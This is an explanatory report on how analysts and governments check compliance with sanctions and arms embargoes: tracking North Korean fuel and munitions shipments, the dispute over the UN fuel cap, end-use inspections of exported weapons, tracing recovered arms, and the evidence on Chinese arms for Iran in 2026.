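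In April 2026 the EU banned certain exports to Kyrgyzstan, its first such ban on an intermediary country. The ban covers computer-controlled metalworking machines and a category of communications equipment that includes network routers. In the first ten months of 2025, Kyrgyzstan's imports of high-priority goods from the EU were 800 per cent higher than before 2022, and its exports of such goods to Russia were 1,200 per cent higher, according to the EU decision quoted in RTVI's *«Это не верность России»*. The Atlantic Council's *EU targets Kyrgyzstan as Brussels seeks to prevent Russian sanctions evasion* reports that the Russian government defended the re-exports as a legitimate pursuit of Kyrgyzstan's own interests.

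These percentages are large partly because Kyrgyzstan used to import so little. Risinger and Hilgenstock found little evidence that Western countries had diverted high-priority goods through the customs union on a large scale, though network equipment was an exception. The Brussels Times opinion piece argues that China and Turkey matter more and that the EU avoided them for political reasons. But evidence against Kyrgyzstan was also easier to find, because its normal imports were small enough for the excess to stand out.

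## Counting deliveries by ship and aircraft

When the supplier and the buyer both leave a delivery out of their trade statistics, outsiders can often still follow the ships or aircraft that carry the goods. They count the journeys, estimate how much each one could have carried, and compare the total with the declared limit. The longest-running example is the tracking of North Korea's fuel imports, which the UN Security Council capped in 2017.

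### Following a ship

Large ships on international voyages must carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts their identity, position, course and speed. Coastal stations and satellites pick up these signals. The crew types in some of the details, including the destination, so these can be false. According to The Insider, the crews of four Russian container ships gave Busan in South Korea as their destination on at least 112 trips to North Korea. Journalists traced the real routes with the help of sailors' photographs.

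A crew can also switch the transponder off. A gap in the signal proves little by itself, because receivers miss ships in crowded waters, but its length limits how far the ship could have gone. Suppose a tanker's signal stops and resumes at the same spot four days later. If the tanker sails at 12 knots (22 km/h) and needs a day to load, it had three days for the round trip and could have reached a port up to 800 km away.

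Analysts then search satellite images of the ports within that distance for a ship of the right length and deck layout. An owner can change a ship's name and flag, but the hull keeps its International Maritime Organization number. *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) therefore gives that number for each of the four container ships. The report is by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea.

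Some tankers never enter the buyer's port and instead pump their fuel to another tanker at sea, which is called a ship-to-ship transfer. Patrol aircraft sometimes photograph the two ships side by side. Analysts have to avoid counting the same fuel twice, once at the transfer and again when the second tanker reaches port. They will also miss some deliveries, because clouds hide ports and satellites do not image them continuously. A count of visits is therefore usually a minimum, but an estimate of the cargo may be too high or too low.

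### Estimating the cargo from the draught

A loaded ship sits lower in the water. Its draught is the depth of the hull below the waterline, and the change in draught gives the weight it has taken on:

**added weight in tonnes ≈ area at the waterline in m² × change in draught in m × 1.025**

A cubic metre of seawater weighs about 1.025 tonnes. Suppose a small tanker has an area of 1,000 square metres at the waterline and leaves port 2 metres lower in the water than when it arrived. It has gained 2,050 tonnes, which is roughly 15,000 barrels of diesel at about 7.5 barrels to the tonne.

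If the analyst misjudges the change in the tanker's draught by 20 centimetres, the estimate will be wrong by 10 per cent. Ballast can cause a larger error. Empty tankers carry seawater to keep them stable and pump it out as they load. If this tanker pumped out 500 tonnes, it took on 2,550 tonnes of fuel, about a quarter more than the 2,050 tonnes estimated from its draught.

### Following an aircraft

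Aircraft also have transponders, and flight-tracking websites collect the signals from ground receivers, many of which belong to hobbyists. Coverage is poor where there are few receivers, and military crews can switch their transponders off.

The MSMT's 2025 report identifies six Russian aircraft (three Il-76s and three larger An-124s) that carried North Korean ballistic missiles and related cargo in November and December 2023. It gives the tail number of each and the transponder code of four, and includes a picture of an Il-76 at Pyongyang's Sunan airport on 27 December.

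An aircraft's maximum payload sets an upper limit on the weight of its cargo. An Il-76 can lift about 48 tonnes and an An-124 about 120, so one flight by each of the six could have moved about 500 tonnes. The actual load is often smaller, because a long flight requires more fuel, which leaves less weight for cargo. Bulky cargo may also fill the hold before the aircraft reaches its weight limit. If crated drones weigh 400 kg each, an Il-76 could lift 120 of them, but it could carry only 40 if its floor has no room for more.

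### The cap on fuel for North Korea

In December 2017, after North Korea tested a long-range missile, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)* limited the country's imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels per calendar year. The resolution also covers indirect supply, and it binds each state's government, its nationals and the ships under its flag. Crude oil has a separate limit of 4 million barrels a year.

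Suppliers must report their deliveries of refined fuel every 30 days to the Security Council committee that oversees the sanctions. The committee publishes the totals by month and by country. Its secretary must alert all states when deliveries reach 75, 90 and 95 per cent of the cap. At 95 per cent, states must stop supplying fuel for the rest of the year.

The published totals depend on the suppliers' own reports, which is their weak point. For 2021, suppliers reported just over 38,000 barrels, while a UN panel of experts had an estimate of at least 525,000, according to NK News' *50 countries say North Korea exceeded its annual cap on oil imports*. Russia reported no deliveries between September 2020 and December 2022, then 67,300 barrels over the next five months, according to NK News' *Russia resumes oil exports to North Korea after two-year hiatus* (2023). The barrels reported for 2021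 must therefore have come from other suppliers, presumably China.

### Visits, capacity and fill

The United States made the first such estimate in 2018. It told the committee that North Korean tankers had probably made 89 deliveries of illicit fuel between 1 January and 30 May, after taking on the fuel from other ships at sea. It could not measure the cargoes, so it calculated the total for different assumptions about how full the tankers were:

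**fuel delivered = visits × average capacity × fill**

Newstalk ZB reported that the US figures came to nearly 1.4 million barrels if the tankers were about 90 per cent full, which implies an average capacity of about 17,500 barrels per tanker.

| Assumed fill | Calculation | Barrels | Compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 89 × 17,500 × 0.25 | 389,000 | 22% below |
| One-third | 89 × 17,500 × 0.333 | 519,000 | 4% above |
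| 50% | 89 × 17,500 × 0.5 | 779,000 | 56% above |
| 90% | 89 × 17,500 × 0.9 | 1,402,000 | 180% above |

The tankers would have exceeded the cap if they were, on average, more than 32 per cent full (500,000 ÷ (89 × 17,500)). Few owners would risk sanctions to send out a tanker less than a third full, so the conclusion that they exceeded the cap does not need a generous assumption about how full they were. It also assumes that the 89 visits were deliveries. If a quarter of them were not, the remaining tankers would have had to be 43 per cent full to reach the cap.

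The same calculation shows how much the evidence varied from year to year.

| Period | Estimate | Fill needed to exceed the cap |
|---|---|---|
| January to May 2018 | Nearly 1.4 million barrels at 90% full | 32% |
| January to October 2019 | Almost 4 million barrels if completely full | 13% |
| 2020 | More than 4 million barrels at 90% full | 11% |
| 2021, completed deliveries | 323,000 barrels at 90% full | Below the cap even if full |
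| 2021, including ships waiting to unload | 526,000 barrels at 90% full | 86% |

The 2019 estimate came from American images, data and calculations that the United Nations panel published in 2020. Assuming fully laden ships, the total was almost eight times the cap, according to The Korea Times (2020). It had increased partly because larger foreign tankers had begun delivering directly to North Korea. For 2020, the Korea Economic Institute's *North Korean Sanctions Evasion* reports an estimate of more than three times the cap even if the ships were only a third full.

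The case for 2021 was much weaker. North Korea had restricted trade because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and satellite images showed only 18 deliveries, according to Global Trade Review's *North Korea oil imports slump but illicit shipments widespread, UN says*. Even if all 18 tankers had been full, they would have delivered about 359,000 barrels. Adding the 38,000 barrels that suppliers reported keeps the total below the cap. The estimate also included ships that were still waiting to unload, and it passed 500,000 barrels only if those ships were nearly full too.

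Deliveries soon rose again. Governments counted 45 tanker deliveries to the port of Nampo from January to August 2022 and estimated the total at nearly 800,000 barrels, according to Global Trade Review's *North Korea scaling up vessel acquisition to dodge fuel import cap* (2023). If that estimate also assumes that the tankers were 90 per cent full, the deliveries would have exceeded the cap even if the tankers had been only about 56 per cent full.

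### The dispute over the estimates

In July 2018 the United States asked the sanctions committee to order a halt to fuel exports for the rest of the year. China and Russia delayed the request and asked for more detail about the 89 deliveries, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and Russia delay US bid to halt refined petroleum exports*. They blocked a similar finding in 2019. The newspaper noted that the two countries were also North Korea's main suppliers.

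It was reasonable to ask for more detail, because the Americans had not measured the fuel and states that had to act on the estimate needed to know which ship had delivered on which day. The UN panel also qualified its conclusion, finding that North Korea was in violation if the American report was accurate. But doubts about how full the tankers were could not justify the suppliers' figures for 2018 to 2020, because the total exceeded the cap even with tankers a third full. To defend those figures, China and Russia would have had to show that many of the visits were not deliveries.

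This dispute was possible because the resolution requires the secretary to act when deliveries reach 95 per cent of the cap but does not specify whether estimates of unreported deliveries count. A supplier could delay the order to stop by not reporting deliveries, then object when another government produced its own figure.

Other governments tried to answer the objections by showing wider support. Fifty countries endorsed the finding for 2021, which was the least certain of the series, and 52 submitted the evidence for 2022. This support made the estimates harder to dismiss as an American accusation, but it did not make them more accurate, since the countries were relying on the same analysis.

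### Tankers at Vostochny

In March 2024 North Korean tankers began collecting fuel at Vostochny, a port in Russia's Far East. The Royal United Services Institute, a London research centre, estimated that deliveries from the port could reach 125,000 barrels within weeks, a quarter of the annual cap (Euromaidan Press, 2024). A US official said Russia shipped more than 165,000 barrels in March alone (Holland, 2024, *Russia Shipping Oil to North Korea Above UN Mandated Levels*).

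The Open Source Centre, a non-profit research group in Britain, counted 43 tanker visits between March and October. The group, which worked with the BBC, estimated the total at more than a million barrels of oil, according to the BBC's *Satellite images show Russia giving N Korea oil, breaking sanctions* (2024). That is about 23,000 barrels a visit. The researchers combined satellite images with transponder data and photographs from maritime patrols, according to Maritime Professional's *North Korea Oil Imports from Russia top U.N. Limits* (2024).

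This evidence was better than the American count of 2018. Babel's *Russia gave North Korea a million barrels of oil, despite the sanctions* reports that the tankers were at a known oil terminal and that the photographs showed how low they sat in the water. The tankers arrived with their transponders off on all 43 trips, so most of these visits might have gone unnoticed without the images.

Suppliers reported about 300,000 barrels for all of 2024, or 60 per cent of the cap, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Even if these tankers carried every reported barrel, at least 700,000 barrels went unreported. Russia could settle the exact amount by publishing the terminal's loading records.

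South Korea's intelligence service estimated that imports from China and Russia in 2025 were more than seven times the cap, or over 3.5 million barrels, according to The Korea Times (2026). An opposition lawmaker released the figure, which is harder to check than the 2024 estimate, which is based on a count of visits to a named port.

### The end of the UN panel

The Security Council set up its panel of experts on North Korea in 2009. The panel had eight members, including a Chinese and a Russian expert, and published 20 reports. The American representative said in a UN debate that the Council had renewed the panel's mandate unanimously for 14 years. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the next renewal, and the mandate expired on 30 April.

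Russia argued that the panel was no longer doing its job, that the sanctions were hurting ordinary North Koreans, and that the Council should review them every year. China also supported an annual review. Other members linked the veto to Russia's alleged purchases of North Korean weapons, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026). The panel had begun to investigate those purchases, and its last report covered the ships involved. Russia therefore had an interest in ending the panel's work, whatever the merits of its complaints about the sanctions.

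The fuel cap and the arms embargo remained in force. The United States began looking for another way to monitor them (Davenport 2024, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*). In October 2024, the United States formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) with Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) had published three reports by September 2026. The first, in May 2025, covered arms transfers between North Korea and Russia and included the fuel figures for 2024. The second, in October 2025, covered cybercrime and North Korean IT workers. The third was *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). The UN panel reported twice a year on the sanctions as a whole, but the MSMT chooses a subject for each report, and neither of the last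 two was about fuel.

### What the successor cannot do

The MSMT can publish without approval from China or Russia, and its members can contribute their own intelligence. But the first report attributes many of its main findings only to "an MSMT participating state", so readers often cannot tell which government made a claim or how it knew.

The experts on the UN panel worked for a body whose decisions bind every member state. In April 2024 three of them travelled to Ukraine to examine the remains of a missile and reported to the sanctions committee that it was North Korean. Under Resolution 2397, states must respond promptly when another government asks about a suspicious cargo, and the panel helped the committee coordinate these requests for shipping records. The duty to respond still exists, but the panel no longer helps enforce it.

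The MSMT has to rely on persuasion. Before publishing its 2026 report, it notified 35 countries and included any replies that offered substantial new information. The participating governments called on the Security Council to restore the old panel in a statement reproduced in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026).

North Korea called the 2026 report illegal, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026). That is weak evidence against the MSMT's standing, because North Korea rejects the UN sanctions too. The more serious problem is that all 11 members are the United States and its allies or close partners, so a government that doubts their motives can no longer turn to a report that Chinese and Russian experts had a chance to challenge from the inside.

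The UN sanctions committee still exists, but as of Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), it had no chair for the year. Some governments have imposed their own sanctions. In October 2026, the MSMT's members and the EU welcomed new sanctions by the United States, Australia and the EU, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

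### Inside a closed hold

Fuel is one of the easier cargoes to estimate, because a tanker at an oil terminal is almost certainly loading oil. But a photograph may not show whether the oil is crude or refined, and the two have separate limits. North Korea has also converted ordinary cargo ships to carry fuel, so a count of tankers can miss some deliveries.

Containers reveal much less. The Open Source Centre tracked 64 shipments of North Korean munitions to Russia over 20 months, totaling nearly 16,000 containers, according to Reuters. Analysts had images of the ships unloading in Russia for 41 voyages. For the other 23, they had only images of the North Korean port of Rajin, where they compared the containers loaded onto each ship with those left on the pier. They checked the counts against 3D models showing that each ship could carry 200 to 500 containers, according to IStories' *Inside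 the Pipeline* (2026).

The number of containers was therefore fairly well established, but estimates of the number of shells differed widely. The Open Source Centre estimated in April 2025 that the ships had delivered between 4.2 and 5.8 million rounds, or about 270 to 370 per container. One MSMT government put deliveries at up to 9 million rounds in 2024 alone, in 49 shipments. That is up to about 184,000 rounds per shipment, while the Open Source Centre's figures imply at most 91,000.

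Much of the difference could come from assumptions about what the containers held. The Open Source Centre counted 122 mm and 152 mm ammunition, while the government's estimate covered a wider mix. A container that holds 20 tonnes can carry 250 rounds weighing 80 kg each with packaging, or 500 weighing 40 kg. In March 2026, IStories published a newer estimate using the Open Source Centre's method. It put the total since mid-2023 at 8 to 11 million rounds, which is still a range of 3 million.

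Investigators can narrow down what containers might hold by tracking them after they leave the ship. The MSMT reported that trains took these containers from the ports to ammunition depots in south-western Russia, so they very likely held munitions. Such evidence is often missing for air cargo. On flights between China and Iran, for example, trackers may know the aircraft and the route but not what was on board. Confirming what a particular container or crate held requires opening it or finding the contents later.

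## Checking delivered weapons and tracing recovered ones

Analysts who track a ship or an aircraft may learn that a crate arrived, but not who has its contents a year later. To find out, an exporting government can ask the buyer to let inspectors see the weapons. If the weapons turn up with somebody else, investigators can use the markings on them to trace the last known lawful owner.

### Certificates and visits

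Before approving a sale, an exporting government usually asks for an end-user certificate, in which the buyer names the body that will hold the weapons and typically promises not to pass them on without the exporter's consent. When the weapons arrive, the importing country's customs service may issue a delivery verification certificate, which confirms that the named buyer has received them. UN guidelines suggest that the certificate should reach the exporter within about 30 days of customs clearance. IANSA and IPIS's *Post-Shipment Control of Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2022) cites officials who were still waiting after six months.

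Both documents depend on the honesty of officials in the importing country, so some exporters also reserve the right to visit. They normally need the buyer's written consent. German inspectors compare the serial numbers on the weapons with the list that the manufacturer supplied before shipment.

What an inspection finds depends on who chooses the weapons to be checked. Suppose an army has secretly sold 25 of its 500 imported rifles. Inspectors who ask to see 50 rifles, picked at random by serial number, have about a 93 per cent chance of picking at least one that was sold. If the army chooses which 50 to display, the inspectors will find nothing wrong.

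### The American programmes

Until 2012, the United States was the only country that made such checks, according to IANSA and IPIS. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers weapons that American companies sell directly to foreign buyers. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers weapons the government sells or gives away. The Commerce Department checks some firearms and goods that also have civilian uses, including AI servers.

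Blue Lantern staff started more than 390 checks in 82 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. They closed more than 350 cases, 27 per cent of them with an unfavourable result, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The share was more than a third the year before.

| Main reasons for an unfavourable result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
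| The foreign party refused to cooperate | 32 | 55 |
| Damaging information, or an unreliable foreign party | 27 | 29 |
| Staff could not confirm the order or the delivery | 10 | 20 |
| Staff could not confirm that the foreign party existed | 1 | 9 |
| The buyer had no secure storage | 11 | 5 |

The reasons for 2025 add up to 118, but 27 per cent of 350 is about 95, so some cases must have had more than one reason. Many checks take place before the State Department grants a licence, when the weapons are still in the United States and an unfavourable result can stop the sale. Such a result therefore does not mean that a weapon went missing. The 27 per cent is also a poor guide to American arms exports in general, because officials use a watch list of about 295,000 names to help decide which transactions to check.

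Golden Sentry has two levels of monitoring. For most equipment, embassy staff have to make only one check per country every three months. Seeing a single item is enough, though it doesn't show that the buyer still has the rest. American officials in Greece told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that they might count seeing equipment in a military parade as a check.

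Sensitive items such as Stinger missiles and night-vision devices get enhanced monitoring. Each year, staff are supposed to check every item by serial number and inspect the sites where the buyer stores them.

This system has struggled in wartime. In June 2023, checks were overdue for 60 per cent of the specially monitored items in Ukraine. By May 2024 the figure was 12 per cent, according to the Pentagon inspector general's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024). Much of the improvement came from letting Ukrainian forces count the weapons and report the results. That was practical in a war zone, but it means the Americans rely more on the party they are checking. Other countries had also passed American weapons on to Ukraine, and the Pentagon's database had no inventory data for 30 per cent of these.

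The share of specially monitored items supplied to Israel for which the Pentagon had records fell from 69 per cent before the war in Gaza to 44 per cent in November 2024, according to *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025). Officials blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. They also could not track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, because Israeli forces had already sent much of the equipment into action.

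As of June 2026, the Pentagon had found no credible evidence of illicit diversion in Ukraine, according to the Lead IG (2026), the inspectors general who oversee the American aid effort. This finding covers theft, resale and misuse, but not weapons captured in battle, which the Pentagon does not count as diverted. It therefore does not show how many American weapons Russia now holds.

When staff do discover a problem, the State Department may not follow it up. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) examined a Pentagon list of 158 possible violations. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019, and could not show that it had assessed most of the others against the legal test for reporting. Of 53 cases still open, 23 were more than three years old. In one case, an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile whose serial number was on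 the list. The department closed that case, although the official responsible told the auditors that he had not investigated it.

GAO also found a conflict of interest at the Commerce Department, where staff who promote American exports to a foreign firearms distributor may later have to inspect the same distributor.

### Inspectors from other countries

In November 2012, Switzerland gave itself the right to inspect delivered weapons, after Swiss hand grenades sold to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had reached Syria through Jordan. In 2024, Swiss government inspectors went to Bangladesh, Malta, Croatia, Serbia, Cyprus and India.

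In February 2025, Swiss inspectors went to Jordan, which refused to let them see certain weapons. They found "no trace" of some others, according to Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors*. The missing weapons may have been in another depot or another country, but Jordan failed the inspection either way. The Swiss parliament has since passed a change to the law under which some buyers would no longer have to promise not to pass weapons on, and Switzerland would lose the right to inspect those buyers. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a national vote on the change.

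Germany checks only small arms and light weapons sold to governments outside the EU, NATO and a few close partners. Its inspectors visited Indonesia, India, Singapore and Brazil in 2025, according to a government report published by the German parliament. The report does not give the results. A buyer that refuses an agreed visit or breaks its promises about the weapons generally gets no more German weapons until it puts the matter right.

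That threat works only if the buyer needs the seller. In 2019 South Africa blocked arms exports to Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Oman and Algeria because they would not accept inspections. Saudi Arabia and the UAE reportedly called the visits a violation of their sovereignty, and a South African trade union warned of job losses. According to IANSA and IPIS, South Africa changed its certificate in May 2020 so that inspections would take place "through diplomatic process", which gave buyers more room to object.

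### From a marking to the last lawful owner

Investigators who find a weapon with an unauthorized user start by photographing all its markings. A rifle usually has a maker's mark, a model, a serial number and sometimes a year or an importer's stamp. The serial number can lead investigators to a single sale. Ammunition has a lot number instead, which may cover thousands of identical rounds, so tracing it may lead to several buyers.

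The investigators then write to the government of the country that made the weapon and ask who bought it. If a foreign army bought it, they ask that army's government what happened to it next. They continue until an owner has no record of a further transfer, denies ever having had the weapon, or does not reply. The diversion probably happened after the last transfer the investigators can document.

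Under the International Tracing Instrument, which UN members adopted in 2005, states should keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and records of imports and exports for at least 20. They should also answer tracing requests, but they can withhold information for national security reasons. The instrument is not legally binding and does not cover ammunition.

A UN panel's investigation in Sudan shows how much tracing can establish. The Security Council has banned arms supplies to the Darfur region since 2004. In November 2024, fighters allied with the Sudanese army stopped a convoy in North Darfur. They said it was carrying supplies to the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the army since April 2023. The fighters posted videos showing the markings on 81 mm mortar shells from the convoy.

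The panel traced the markings to Bulgaria. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the Bulgarian government had replied to the panel that it exported shells with the same numbers to the UAE in 2019. Bulgaria also told Reuters that the UAE had never asked for permission to pass them on. Bulgaria's answer linked the shells in the desert convoy to a named buyer, but only the UAE's records could show what had happened to them in the five years after the sale. The UAE denied arming the RSF and did not publicly explain how the shells had left its possession.

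Without that explanation, it is unclear whether the UAE sent the shells to the RSF, a thief took them from an Emirati depot, or the UAE gave them to an ally elsewhere who passed them on. GKKE (2025), a German church body that monitors arms exports, reports growing signs since mid-2024 that the UAE was indirectly supplying the RSF with weapons, including European ones. It adds that the UAE had supported armed groups in Libya and Yemen in similar ways. This makes a deliberate transfer more likely but does not establish the route these shells took.

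When a weapon is recovered soon after its sale, fewer explanations of how it got there are plausible. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons recovered in wars, traced an anti-tank missile that Bulgaria exported to the US Army through an American dealer in December 2015. Iraqi forces recovered it from Islamic State 59 days later. The organisation concluded that the United States had supplied such weapons to Syrian opposition forces and that Islamic State had obtained some from them.

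### What a component's date can prove

A weapon with no serial number may still contain dated parts. Chipmakers often print a four-digit date code on their chips, such as 2512 for the twelfth week of 2025. A weapon can't have been assembled before its newest original part was made, so the latest date on its original parts gives the earliest possible date of assembly.

Suppose State A promises to stop supplying drones to State B on 1 January 2025. In June, investigators recover one of A's drones in B and find a chip with the date code 2512, meaning week 12 of 2025. If the chip is original and A assembled the drone, A delivered it after the promise took effect, either directly or through someone else. A could reply that B replaced a broken circuit board or built the drone from older parts. Investigators can test this by looking for other recent dates, especially in sealed units that soldiers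 are unlikely to open.

Old components do not prove that A is innocent, because factories keep chips in stock for years. A drone whose newest part dates from 2022 may still have left A in 2025.

Conflict Armament Research used this method on a missile that struck the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv on 2 January 2024 and that UN experts later identified as North Korean. Its investigators recorded more than 290 foreign electronic components, many of them made between 2021 and 2023, and concluded that the missile was assembled no earlier than March 2023. North Korea must therefore have delivered it to Russia within the next ten months, long after the Security Council had banned purchases of such weapons.

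The dates also show a breach in the other direction. The Security Council banned supplies of electrical equipment to North Korea in December 2017, before these chips were made, so somebody must have supplied them after the ban. The dates do not identify the supplier, and a manufacturer may know only the first distributor that bought a batch.

### How UN panels establish a violation

UN expert panels cannot search premises, but peacekeepers in countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo have had a mandate to seize illegally imported weapons, which gives the experts more items to trace. The experts can also recommend sanctions against people and companies.

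Panels follow standards that a Security Council working group recommended in 2006. They should give the accused a chance to respond, and they should rely on documents they have verified and on what they have seen themselves. When such evidence is unavailable, the experts on the Congo, for example, have required at least three independent and reliable sources. Three sources are worth little more than one if they all learned of a shipment from the same intelligence service, so the experts have to find out how each source knows.

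Even a well-documented finding may have little effect. *UN Arms Embargoes under Scrutiny* (Vorrath 2024), a study for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), finds weaknesses in what embargoes cover, how states report on them and what happens after a violation.

Most embargoes ban "arms and related materiel" without listing the goods covered, although the Council has used detailed lists for North Korea. The lack of a list causes disputes over civilian drones and parts for home-made bombs. Only a minority of states report on how they enforce an embargo, and their reports follow no common format. The panels therefore have to find out for themselves much of what governments were supposed to tell them.

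Many embargoes also allow deliveries to government forces, and some of those weapons end up with the groups the embargo is meant to disarm. A rebel's rifle may have entered the country lawfully, so a panel has to establish who supplied it and whom it was for. In Yemen, a panel found that weapons from the government and its Saudi-led allies were spreading and could reach the Houthi rebels. In 2016 it suggested giving the sanctions committee advance notice of deliveries to government forces, but the Security Council did not adopt the idea.

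An embargo's geographical limits can create a similar gap. The embargo on Sudan covers only Darfur, and the government is supposed to ask the committee before moving weapons there. By 2022, the committee had received no such requests, while the panel reported that violations continued unhindered. If the Bulgarian shells had been found in Khartoum, the panel would also have needed evidence that they were meant for Darfur.

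Sanctions committees decide by consensus, so any of the 15 members can block a response. Vorrath counted 20 people and entities on the Somalia sanctions list at the end of 2022, only three of which were listed for breaking the arms embargo. Vorrath also cites research that found UN and other multilateral embargoes sometimes cut arms imports significantly, but much of that evidence dates from the 2000s.

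### Recovered weapons are not a random sample

Traced weapons can prove that a supplier broke a ban, but they don't reliably show how much it delivered. Suppose a militia receives 1,000 rifles from State A and 1,000 from State C. It gives A's rifles to fighters at the front and C's to guards in the rear. If its enemies capture 20 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second, investigators will see 200 rifles from A and 20 from C. State A will appear to have supplied 91 per cent of the rifles, although it supplied half.

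Investigators could correct for this if they knew the capture rates, but they rarely do. Other biases are even harder to measure. Soldiers are more likely to photograph an unfamiliar missile than a common rifle, and governments may display the captured weapons that embarrass their opponents. A supplier that grinds off serial numbers won't appear among the successful traces.

Finding no weapons from a banned supplier is also weak evidence that it has kept its promise. If 1 per cent of a force's drones came from that supplier, even a random sample of 100 would contain none of them 37 per cent of the time. Investigators would have to examine about 300 drones to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

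Seizing a whole cargo avoids some of these problems. In January 2023 the US Navy stopped a fishing boat carrying more than 2,000 assault rifles to Yemen, so investigators could count every rifle on board. But the total smuggled by sea also depends on how many boats got through. If the navy stopped half of all such cargoes, the smugglers sent about 4,000 rifles, but if it stopped one in ten, they sent about 20,000.

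## Reaching a finding from partial evidence: Chinese arms for Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American officials soon suspected that China was helping Iran rearm, and President Donald Trump said more than once that China's president, Xi Jinping, had promised not to. Inspectors had no right to open crates in either country, so anyone judging whether China kept that promise had to combine leaks, sanctions notices, customs data and denials.

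### What China is said to have promised

Nearly everything public about the promise comes from American officials. In April Trump said he had written to Xi asking him not to arm Iran, and that Xi had written back "saying that essentially he's not doing that", according to The Standard's *Trump says China agrees not to arm Iran* (2026). Xi's reply, as Trump described it, was about what China was doing at the time, but Trump announced that China had "agreed not to send weapons to Iran".

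Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. On 24 July Trump wrote that Xi had told him there that he would not, "under any circumstances, give or sell Weapons" to Iran, and that this "included Chinese Companies" (Guldogan, 2026, *Trump warns China, Russia against providing arms to Iran*). China did not immediately comment on Trump's account, according to Samaa TV's *Trump says Xi, Putin assured him they won't supply weapons to Iran*.

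Xi visited Washington in late September. The US ambassador to China, David Perdue, said afterwards that Trump had warned Xi against supporting Iran and received assurances that China would not, according to AsiaOne's *Trump warns Xi over Chinese support for Iran, receives assurances* (2026). The Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi hoped the United States and Iran would return to talks. Al-Monitor's *Despite fanfare, Xi shows Trump no sign of breaking with Iran* (2026) found no public indication that China had agreed to cut any of its support.

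| Date of the exchange | Who described it | What it covered | Private companies | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, by letter | Trump | Giving Iran weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| May, in Beijing | Trump, in July | Giving or selling weapons | Included | Not mentioned |
| September, in Washington | Perdue | Support for Iran | Not mentioned | Included in the American demand |

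Perdue said the United States had told China that any direct or indirect help was unacceptable, "whether it be intelligence or parts or military equipment" (quoted in Ravid (2026), *Trump asked Xi to stop supporting Iran*). He did not say that China had accepted each item, so a Chinese official could admit that companies had sold Iran drone motors and still deny breaking the promise that Trump described in July.

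Trump's version also does not cover supply through other countries. In the same post, he wrote that the United States sold weapons to NATO countries rather than to Ukraine, and that he had "no idea" how those countries distributed them. China could likewise say that it had no idea what an African or Asian buyer did with the missiles it bought.

The UN arms embargo on Iran is much more precise. Security Council Resolution 1929, from 2010, requires states to prevent the supply of major weapons to Iran, directly or indirectly, from their territory or by their nationals. The resolution takes its list of weapons from the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which has included shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles since 2003. Britain, France and Germany restored the embargo in September 2025 through a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, but China and Russia call that step invalid and say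 the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025.

### The evidence from April to November

An arms delivery moves from intention to contract to dispatch to arrival. Evidence of one stage does not prove that the next happened, because buyers can run out of money, governments can withdraw permission and customs officers can stop cargoes.

On 11 April CNN reported that American intelligence pointed to a Chinese plan to deliver shoulder-fired missiles to Iran within weeks. *US intelligence indicates China is preparing weapons shipment to Iran* (Bertrand, Britzky and Cohen) cited three people familiar with the intelligence. Two of them said there were signs that China would route the missiles through third countries to hide their origin. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the information untrue and said that China had never provided weapons to any party to the conflict. The embassy's statement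 about the past could have been accurate even if the plan was real, because the intelligence concerned a future shipment.

Trump had said that a shoulder-fired missile brought down an American F-15 over Iran the week before, but it was unclear who had made the missile. A fragment with Chinese markings would not have shown that China supplied it recently, because Iran could have bought it years earlier. Investigators would have needed a production date, as they did for the North Korean missile that hit Kharkiv.

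The New York Times reported on the subject again in May, the week of the Beijing summit. According to Adevărul's *Firme chineze ar fi discutat livrări secrete de armament către Iran*, a Romanian summary of the report, American officials had intelligence that Chinese companies and Iranian officials had discussed arms sales through third countries, at least one of them in Africa. The American officials disagreed about whether any weapons had left for those countries. They had seen no sign of Chinese weapons being used against American or Israeli forces since the war began.

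On 10 June the United States imposed sanctions on 13 people and organisations in Iran, Belarus, China and Hong Kong, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US imposes sanctions on networks buying anti-aircraft missiles for Iran*. One was Armory Alliance, a broker in Belarus. In *Disrupting Iran's Weapons Procurement* (2026), the US State Department accuses it of acting as an intermediary between companies in China and Iran, and of helping to arrange the purchase of "hundreds" of shoulder-fired missile systems and their shipment to Iran. The department also says Armory Alliance tried to send the shipments through third countries and conceal the true end user.

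This was more specific than the earlier leaks, and the government said it on the record. But the wording does not make clear whether a shipment left China, because a broker can be "involved in facilitating" a shipment that is stopped at the airport.

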